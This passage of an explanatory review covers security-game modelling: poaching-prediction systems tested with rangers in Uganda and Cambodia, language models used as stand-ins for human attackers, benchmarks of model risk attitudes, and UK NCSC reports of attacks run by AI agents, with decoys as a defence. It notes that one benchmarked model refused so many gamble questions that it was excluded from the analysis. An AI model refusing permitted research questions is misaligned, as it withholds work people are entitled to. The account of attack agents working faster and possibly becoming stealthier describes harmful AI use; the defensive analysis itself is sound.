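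Gholami and colleagues also returned to a two-layer model, which took account of attacks in neighbouring cells. When its predictions overrode those of the trees throughout the regularly patrolled part of the park, the score for 2014 fell from 6.18 to 1.44. When they did so only in the few districts with the most poaching per kilometre walked, with separate weights for each district, the score was 6.44, slightly above the original 6.18. Gholami and colleagues conclude that poachers behave differently in different parts of the park. The results also suggest that the two-layer model helps only where rangers find many snares.

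### Tests with rangers

Historical records can test a forecast only in places where rangers chose to go. Kar, Ford and colleagues therefore sent rangers for a month to two areas that INTERCEPT had flagged and that rangers had seldom visited. The patrols made 25 finds, including a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares. That was about eleven times the previous monthly average of 2.28 in and around those areas.

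Most of that increase comes from 19 signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without them, the comparison is 6 finds against about 2. Rangers had also rarely searched there before, so any determined search might have beaten the average. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

The next test had a comparison group. From November 2016 to March 2017, rangers patrolled 27 areas of nine square kilometres each, without knowing what the model had predicted for them. The decision trees had flagged at least half of the cells in five areas and fewer than half in the other 22.

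| Predicted risk | Areas | Kilometres walked | Snare finds | Areas with a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 130 | 15 | 2 |
| Low | 22 | 322 | 4 | 3 |

Rangers found about nine times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas. Gholami and colleagues stress this figure, but only five areas had any finds, and the average and standard deviation they report imply that 12 of the 15 finds came from one area. If the five areas had been scattered at random, two or more would have fallen in the high-risk group about 22% of the time. The rangers also walked nearly twice as far in each high-risk area. IEEE Spectrum's *This AI Hunts Poachers* reports a similar tenfold difference from an eight-month trial across the park, though that trial may have continued the same test.

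Xu, Gholami and colleagues then ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They again hid the predictions from the rangers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| Test | Predicted risk | Cells searched | Cells with poaching | Kilometres walked per cell | Cells with poaching per 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
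| Murchison Falls, late 2017 | High | 18 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Murchison Falls, early 2018 | High | 36 | 17 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Srepok, winter 2018–19 | High | 42 | 14 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |

When Xu and colleagues count finds per cell, the forecast ranks the risk groups correctly in every test. In Murchison Falls, however, rangers walked much further in the high-risk cells, and longer searches find more snares. Per kilometre walked, rangers found no more in the high-risk cells than in the medium-risk ones. That figure is probably too low for the high-risk cells, since the fourth kilometre in a cell should reveal less than the first. The Srepok test is the most convincing because rangers covered each group about equally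 and the differences remained. A second round there gave similar results. Rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in a month, against the usual two or three hundred, but the park's ranger force had more than doubled since 2016.

These tests measure whether the forecasts predict where snares are. None compares a park that uses the forecasts with one that doesn't, so they can't show how much poaching the forecasts prevent.

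### Why the behavioural models lost

Quantal response and SUQR came from games with eight gates, known payoffs and dozens of recorded choices per game. The park has 2,522 cells, and over six years rangers found poaching in fewer than 5% of the cell-and-season combinations they recorded. Kar and colleagues blame the sparse, noisy data for CAPTURE's failure, and add that decision trees can represent relationships that a weighted sum can't. For example, a cell might attract poachers only if it is close to a village and has many antelope. A tree can represent this with two splits, while a weighted sum gives each feature the same effect everywhere.

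The payoffs in the park are also unknown, whereas laboratory players see each gate's reward on the screen. Researchers use animal density and distance as substitutes, but someone hunting elephants for ivory and someone snaring antelope for food want different things from the same cell. A noise parameter can't correct the model's score when it is wrong, as the gate games had already shown.

Perhaps most important, poachers cannot see the patrol coverage. Every model descended from the Stackelberg game is built on the assumption that attackers react to the patrol plan, and CAPTURE includes the current coverage in its score. Poachers seldom meet a ranger. Of 89,491 observations that patrols logged in Queen Elizabeth between 2010 and 2016, 2,063 concerned poaching and only 111 were sightings of poachers. Patrols also tend to go where rangers have found snares before, so heavy coverage and heavy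 poaching occur together in the records. A model that doesn't correct for this may wrongly predict that rangers attract poachers, as SUQR did in the online poaching game.

A classifier avoids these problems by predicting where snares will be from past poaching, without modelling how poachers decide where to set them. Its predictions are reliable while patrols stay roughly as they were, but it cannot predict where poachers would go if rangers doubled their effort in the north. That depends on how poachers respond to patrols, if they respond at all.

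### Deterrence and displacement

Surprisingly little evidence showed that patrols deter snaring. An earlier study of four protected areas had found that more patrolling reduced snaring in only one of them. Other studies did not separate the effect of past patrols from that of current ones, which matters because rangers who search a cell more thoroughly this month will find more snares, however much they patrolled it last month.

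In 2020, Xu, Perrault and colleagues, in *Game Theory on the Ground*, used seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls to separate the two. Their model gives each cell its own baseline and computes

score = baseline + β × current patrol effort + γ × past patrol effort

The chance that rangers find poaching follows from the score through the same S-shaped formula as CAPTURE's first layer. If patrols deter poachers, γ should be negative, and it was in every version Xu, Perrault and colleagues tried. In Queen Elizabeth, one standard deviation more patrolling in one quarter lowered the odds of finding poaching in the next by about 7%. From one year to the next, the drop was 26%. When they replaced past patrol effort with past finds, the drops grew to 9% and 40%. The researchers suggest that poachers rarely notice a patrol but do notice when a snare has disappeared.

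Chance could explain part of the second result. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in only one of the seven years, and chance alone decides which. The year after the find is always empty, while a year that follows an empty one has a find about one time in six. Because the model estimates each cell's baseline from the same few years, this pattern can appear as deterrence in its estimates. Removing snares also leaves fewer to find later, even if the poachers carry on as before. The estimates for past patrol effort are less affected by this chance pattern, so the smaller effects they show are probably the better guide to deterrence.

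The study reports no standard errors, and several rows for the two parks are almost identical despite covering different places and periods, which suggests a mistake in the tables. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

The evidence for displacement, meaning that poachers move to nearby cells instead of giving up, is weaker still. The paper describes displacement as the effect of patrols in neighbouring cells, but its formula uses past finds of poaching in those cells. A cell surrounded by snares last season is likely to have some this season because poachers are active in the area, even if none of them moved. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, a 2021 planning study that reuses the Queen Elizabeth data, also reports a positive effect for patrols in neighbouring cells, from one month to the next. That fits displacement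 better, although rangers who concentrate on a busy district would produce some of the same pattern.

If the deterrence is real, poachers respond to risk, but this is almost no evidence of their risk attitude. A poacher who cares only about average earnings would also leave a place where rangers keep taking the snares. To distinguish this poacher from a risk-averse one, researchers would need to know what poachers earn, what a snare costs them and how likely they think arrest is. The 111 sightings in Queen Elizabeth led to 54 arrests or fines, so for most poachers the usual loss was probably just a wire snare. The stronger response to lost snares than to patrols is consistent with the online poaching game, in which players tended to change their choices after a failure.

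### What PAWS uses now

By late 2020, PAWS was part of SMART, the software in which rangers around the world log their patrols, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020). The system that Xu, Gholami and colleagues prepared for this step forecasts with a group of classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data. Some ignore empty records from cells where rangers barely walked, since those records are the least trustworthy. The classifiers can be Gaussian processes, a statistical method that reports how uncertain each forecast is, and the planner values a patrol in a cell as

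value = chance of finding poaching × (1 − β × uncertainty)

With β at 1, a cell with a 40% chance and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.20, and one with a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.27, so the planner sends rangers to the second. The risk attitude in the formula is the defender's. Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty raises the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but they calculated that gain from the model's own forecasts and did not measure it in a park.

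Two later systems come from the same research group. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security*, published in March 2025, forecasts snares with a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images, and plans for the worst case among forecasts close to the learned one. Its squared error was 23.46, 4% lower than the 24.40 of linear regression. Kong, Wang and colleagues followed in August 2025 with WildFlow, which starts from a linear forecast and adjusts it with a related technique. On a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, WildFlow scored 0.411 in Murchison Falls, where the best rival method scored 0.384. In Queen Elizabeth it scored 0.205, and the best rival, logistic regression, scored 0.186.

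WildFlow has no payoffs, no λ and no probability weighting. Its only input related to human behaviour is the previous month's patrol effort, which lets the model learn any deterrence from the data. Like CAPTURE, it accounts separately for the chance that rangers miss a snare. Without the layer that does this, the average score in Murchison Falls falls from 0.411 to about 0.30, while replacing the linear starting point with random noise lowers it much less, to about 0.37. So modelling the rangers' mistakes has proved more useful than modelling the poachers' reasoning. Kong and colleagues planned trials with rangers in Uganda and Nigeria but had not yet run them.

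Research on planning methods still uses explicit models of poachers. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, from October 2026, simulates poachers in Lobéké National Park who choose among 23 places in response to 23 possible patrol schedules, using a rule equivalent to quantal response. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, from November 2026, adds formal measures of risk to a wildlife game. Both take their game from GUARD, a benchmark that places the targets using records of where animals live, but the researchers choose the formula for the poachers' behavior.

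## Attackers who use AI, and AI as a stand-in for attackers

Studying human volunteers is slow and expensive. The online poaching game took nearly a year to run, and the GAMBiT team struggled to find enough skilled hackers. A planner could instead put the same choices to a language model and have results within hours. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) proposes this for cybersecurity, on the grounds that models trained on large amounts of human writing can simulate human-like reasoning. Hans and colleagues used a language model for a smaller task, finding signs of loss aversion in notes that human hackers had written, and did not have it make choices in the hackers' place.

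### Language models in place of volunteers

The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a language model on volunteers' recorded choices in psychology experiments, written out as plain text. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the instructions and everything that has happened so far. To simulate a person, it produces a choice, the experiment adds the result to the text, and the process repeats. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes this simulation step by step.

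*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the two-step task. A person picks one of two options, and each usually leads to a particular second choice, where the rewards keep changing. Some people work out which first option is likely to lead to the best reward, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur's average log-loss in predicting people's choices was 0.51, which corresponds to giving the choice a person actually made a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When Centaur performed the task itself, its mix of the two strategies looked much like people's.

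*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it, and that such a system would probably fit any data with regularities, whether or not people had produced the data. This may not matter to a defender who needs only a good forecast, but it matters once the defence changes, because the training data don't show how intruders will react to a new kind of deception. The decision trees that forecast snares in Uganda have the same weakness.

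Language models without this extra training resemble people less. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews experiments in which models shared money more fairly than people did and cooperated more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Models also came closer to the theoretical equilibrium in the beauty contest, where players each guess a number and the guess closest to some fraction of the average wins. These differences persisted across model generations and prompt styles. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites findings that more capable models play closer to equilibrium and less like people, so they may be worse stand-ins for human attackers.

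Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, compared how well quantal response fits people and AI models. They took twelve two-player games that people had played in an earlier study and collected 201,600 decisions on the same games from six models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For each game and pairing, they chose the λ that made quantal response fit best. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the forecast matches the observed frequencies exactly. The average error was 0.009 when people played people and 0.243 when models played models. This means that the probabilities quantal response gave to the observed outcomes were roughly 1% too low in the human games and 22% too low in the AI games.

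The gap remained even when the researchers let λ grow without limit. Their own more flexible formula, which allows the two players' choices to be correlated, lowered the AI error only to 0.235. Quantal response greatly improved forecasts in the gate games. But it suits people and describes GPT-5 models badly, so a planner who estimated λ from those models would be using a formula that fits them poorly.

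Language models don't always differ from people in the same direction. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. Players gained 3 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss. Some of the programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, so a player who found the pattern could average at least 2.6 points a round, compared with 0.67 for random play. The strongest models won more often than people. Wang and colleagues also searched automatically for short programs that predicted each player's moves, and the best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in more detail than the best one for people. An attacker who watches patrols is also looking for patterns, so a schedule that a language model can exploit may still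 be safe from most people.

People did better at Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments with more than 200 people and with strategies from several popular language models. The models submitted simpler, more stereotyped allocations and lost to people, who more often reasoned to an intermediate depth. Of these games, Colonel Blotto is the closest to a security game, because the defender's basic problem is also how to divide a limited force.

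No published experiment seems to have given people and language models the same gates to attack or the same deceptive warnings, so we don't know how much their choices differ in a security game. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, had models play two classic games as cybersecurity scenarios, but compared their choices with theory and across languages, not with people's choices.

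### Gambles put to language models

A language model might still be a useful stand-in if it had a human attitude to risk. Early results suggested that models were too cautious. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared answers to lottery questions from two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with those of real respondents in four datasets. Both models were generally more risk-averse than the people, GPT-4o more so than o1-mini, and the estimates of risk aversion differed between questions asked in English and in Chinese.

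Newer models behave differently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times and estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it switches away from the gamble. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model that accepts a sure 10 but refuses a sure 9 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. A lower certainty equivalent means more caution.

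OpenAI's full-size models moved from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less steadily. GPT-5.4 nano, at 7.06, was more cautious than the GPT-4 version, but all the GPT-5.6 models were within half a token of neutrality. A planner's correction for GPT-4o's excess caution would therefore be wrong for its successors.

Mikaelson and colleagues also rewrote the question in 68 ways, for instance by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times" or by adding that a financial adviser would review the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers. Claude Opus 5 varied by up to about 0.9 tokens even after the researchers set aside the most extreme fifth of the variants. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable model, but its higher scores measure variation, so it was the least stable.)

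Answers to one question were consistent, but the attitude was not the same in every setting. The columns of the table differ only in who was to receive the tokens.

| Model | Tokens for the model itself | Tokens for a person | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
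| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious on a person's behalf than on their own, and the other four made no clear distinction. When the average value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted for certainty grew from about 5% to 15%. At the highest stakes, they would take a sure $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting a discount of about 8%. People also become more cautious as real stakes rise, and the models may have learned this from human writing or from safety training.

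The trend towards neutrality comes from newer models ignoring the story more often, not from better arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues examined the written reasoning and found that most of the older models had also worked out the averages correctly but let the details of the story override them. The Claude Opus line was the exception and stayed cautious. Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis. It refused one question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. A planner who used it to simulate a burglar would have to deal with missing data before assessing its attitude to risk.

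Most of these models also switch abruptly from the gamble to the sure amount, whereas people switch gradually. In the gate games, most people's choices missed the gate with the best average. A model that calculates averages and always acts on them would almost never miss it, so testing a defence against that model would be close to testing it against the perfectly rational attacker that ARMOR assumed. The defence might pass that test and still do badly against people, as the DOBSS plans did.

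The benchmark used only even chances, so we can only guess whether the models would calculate averages in a security game. It cannot show whether a model overweights a 10% chance of capture. Its basic gambles contained no losses, so it does not measure loss aversion either. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

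*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared choices made from stated odds with choices made after seeing sample outcomes, which is closer to learning by watching patrols. Models built for step-by-step reasoning changed little between stated odds and samples of 20 or 100 outcomes. Conversational models changed more, and their choices looked more human as the samples shrank. People shifted by at least 6% between stated odds and samples. A reasoning model would therefore be a poor substitute for a burglar who has watched a building for a few nights, because learning from experience changes its choices less than it changes people's.

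### Simulated people against a learning program

When a defender uses AI to plan against human attackers, the two sides follow different decision rules. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated such interactions with programs in place of the humans. These programs follow prospect theory, with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992.

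The AI player is a simple learning program, not a language model. It keeps an estimate of what each action earns and moves that estimate 1% of the way towards each new result. It picks the action with the highest estimate, except that it tries a random action 30% of the time at first and 1% of the time by the end. The "learning" simulated human learns in a similar way but applies prospect theory to its estimates before choosing. The "aware" simulated human knows all the payoffs from the start. The researchers varied the reference point, which could follow the player's own recent payoffs, the payoff it expected or its opponent's recent payoffs. They paired the players in seven games with two options each and ran every pairing for 50,000 rounds, with and without a memory of the last two rounds.

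In their prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. All but two pairings ended in mutual defection, and both exceptions paired a learning human with another simulated human. In one, the learning human cooperated about 10% of the time against an aware human. Waldner and colleagues could not say why. One possible cause is a rule that makes a player choose partly at random when two actions look almost equally good.

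The game is a weak test of risk attitudes because defecting is better whatever the other player does, and loss aversion makes losses feel larger without changing their order. The aware human has a similar problem in every game. It works out its opponent's best reply to each of its own actions and ranks the results as if they were certain. This leaves no probabilities to distort, so it would choose the same actions without prospect theory, except perhaps in near-ties.

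Another of the seven games, Ochs' game, can be read as a small security game. An attacker chooses between a target worth 4 points and one worth 1, while a defender with a single guard earns a point for guarding the target under attack. If both players care only about average payoffs, the defender guards the 4-point target 80% of the time, which gives the attacker the same average payoff from either target (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). (The paper prints the players' probabilities in the opposite order, but its payoffs imply these figures.) In an earlier analysis cited by Waldner and colleagues, Leclerc put the figure at about 95% when both players follow prospect theory. One reason is that the attacker overweights a small chance of the large prize, so the defender has to make that chance even smaller.

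Across all seven games, Waldner and colleagues found results ranging from barely distinguishable behaviour to anomalies that theory had predicted, along with a few they did not expect. They do not offer the model as a forecast of how people will behave. It represents people using the 1992 parameters, and later studies of gambles have found different values for most of them.

There is little evidence from real people to compare with the simulation. Zhao and colleagues include human–AI pairs, but they built them by combining the separate choice frequencies of people and models that never played each other. Dagaev and colleagues found that people who did face language models, in the Colonel Blotto tournaments, hardly changed their strategies. Human defenders who did the same would plan for AI attackers as they would for human ones.

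### A person sets the goal and software attacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that others had written for authorised security testing. It exploited no new weaknesses, but it worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from its failures at once and cost little to run.

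In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected skilled people to stay involved in advanced attacks. In its December 2026 post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the agency warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Someone who uses such software still decides whether to attack, which organisation to attack, how much to spend and when to stop, and is still the one who can go to prison. Models of human risk attitudes could apply to all of these decisions, but delegating the attack to software may change the payoffs. In the two-target example, the attacker loses 10 points if captured at A and 2 if captured at B, which is why prospect theory predicts an attack on B while expected utility predicts A. Suppose the attacker works remotely through software and loses only 1 point if detected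 at either target, while the rewards (6 at A and 7 at B) and the coverages (0.1 and 0.4) stay the same. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 5.3 for A and 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.8 for B. Prospect theory with its usual parameters gives 3.2 and 1.9. Both theories now predict A, because the possible losses are too small for loss aversion to have much effect.

We can only guess how operators see their own risk. The NCSC describes what the software does but gives no data on how the people behind it weigh the chance of arrest. They may feel safer than they are, or the threat of prison may never have deterred them. An experiment could test the effect of delegation by giving volunteers money they could lose and letting half of them attack through an agent.

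Attempts that take little effort also weaken an assumption behind every model of target choice, that an attacker picks one target and leaves the others alone. An operator who can send software to both A and B as easily as to one of them has no need to choose. A forecast of which target comes first is then useful mainly for deciding what to protect or repair first.

Once an attack is under way, the software may choose which machine to try next, how long to persist after a failure and whether to risk setting off alarms. Evidence from human attackers is a poor guide to these choices. IARPA excluded tools aimed only at non-human attackers from ReSCIND, so its experiments do not show whether a cue based on loss aversion would work on an agent. Students who believed they had found every flaw in a website stopped searching early, but an agent with an exhaustive search routine would not have that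 reason to stop. For now the agents do not seem cautious, because the NCSC finds their activity noisy and easy to detect. That may reflect how programmers designed the tools more than any attitude to risk in the underlying model, and the agency warns that later versions may focus more on stealth.

Which model the operator uses also matters. According to the NCSC, attackers often use cheap open models, and the gambles show that one model's risk attitude is a poor guide to another's. The gambles also don't show whether an agent takes on the caution or boldness of the person instructing it.

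Decoys need fewer assumptions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC advises defenders to plant fake credentials and other tripwires where no legitimate user would go. These give early warning and use up the agent's time and its budget of attempts. Suppose a network has 50 real machines and 50 decoys, as in the Tularosa study, and the agent cannot tell them apart. With a budget for 40 machines, it reaches 20 real ones on average, compared with 40 without decoys. With a budget for 100, it reaches all 50 real machines, and the decoys only delay it and raise the alarm. A human operator sets that budget, so the decoys' value depends on how much the operator will spend before giving up.
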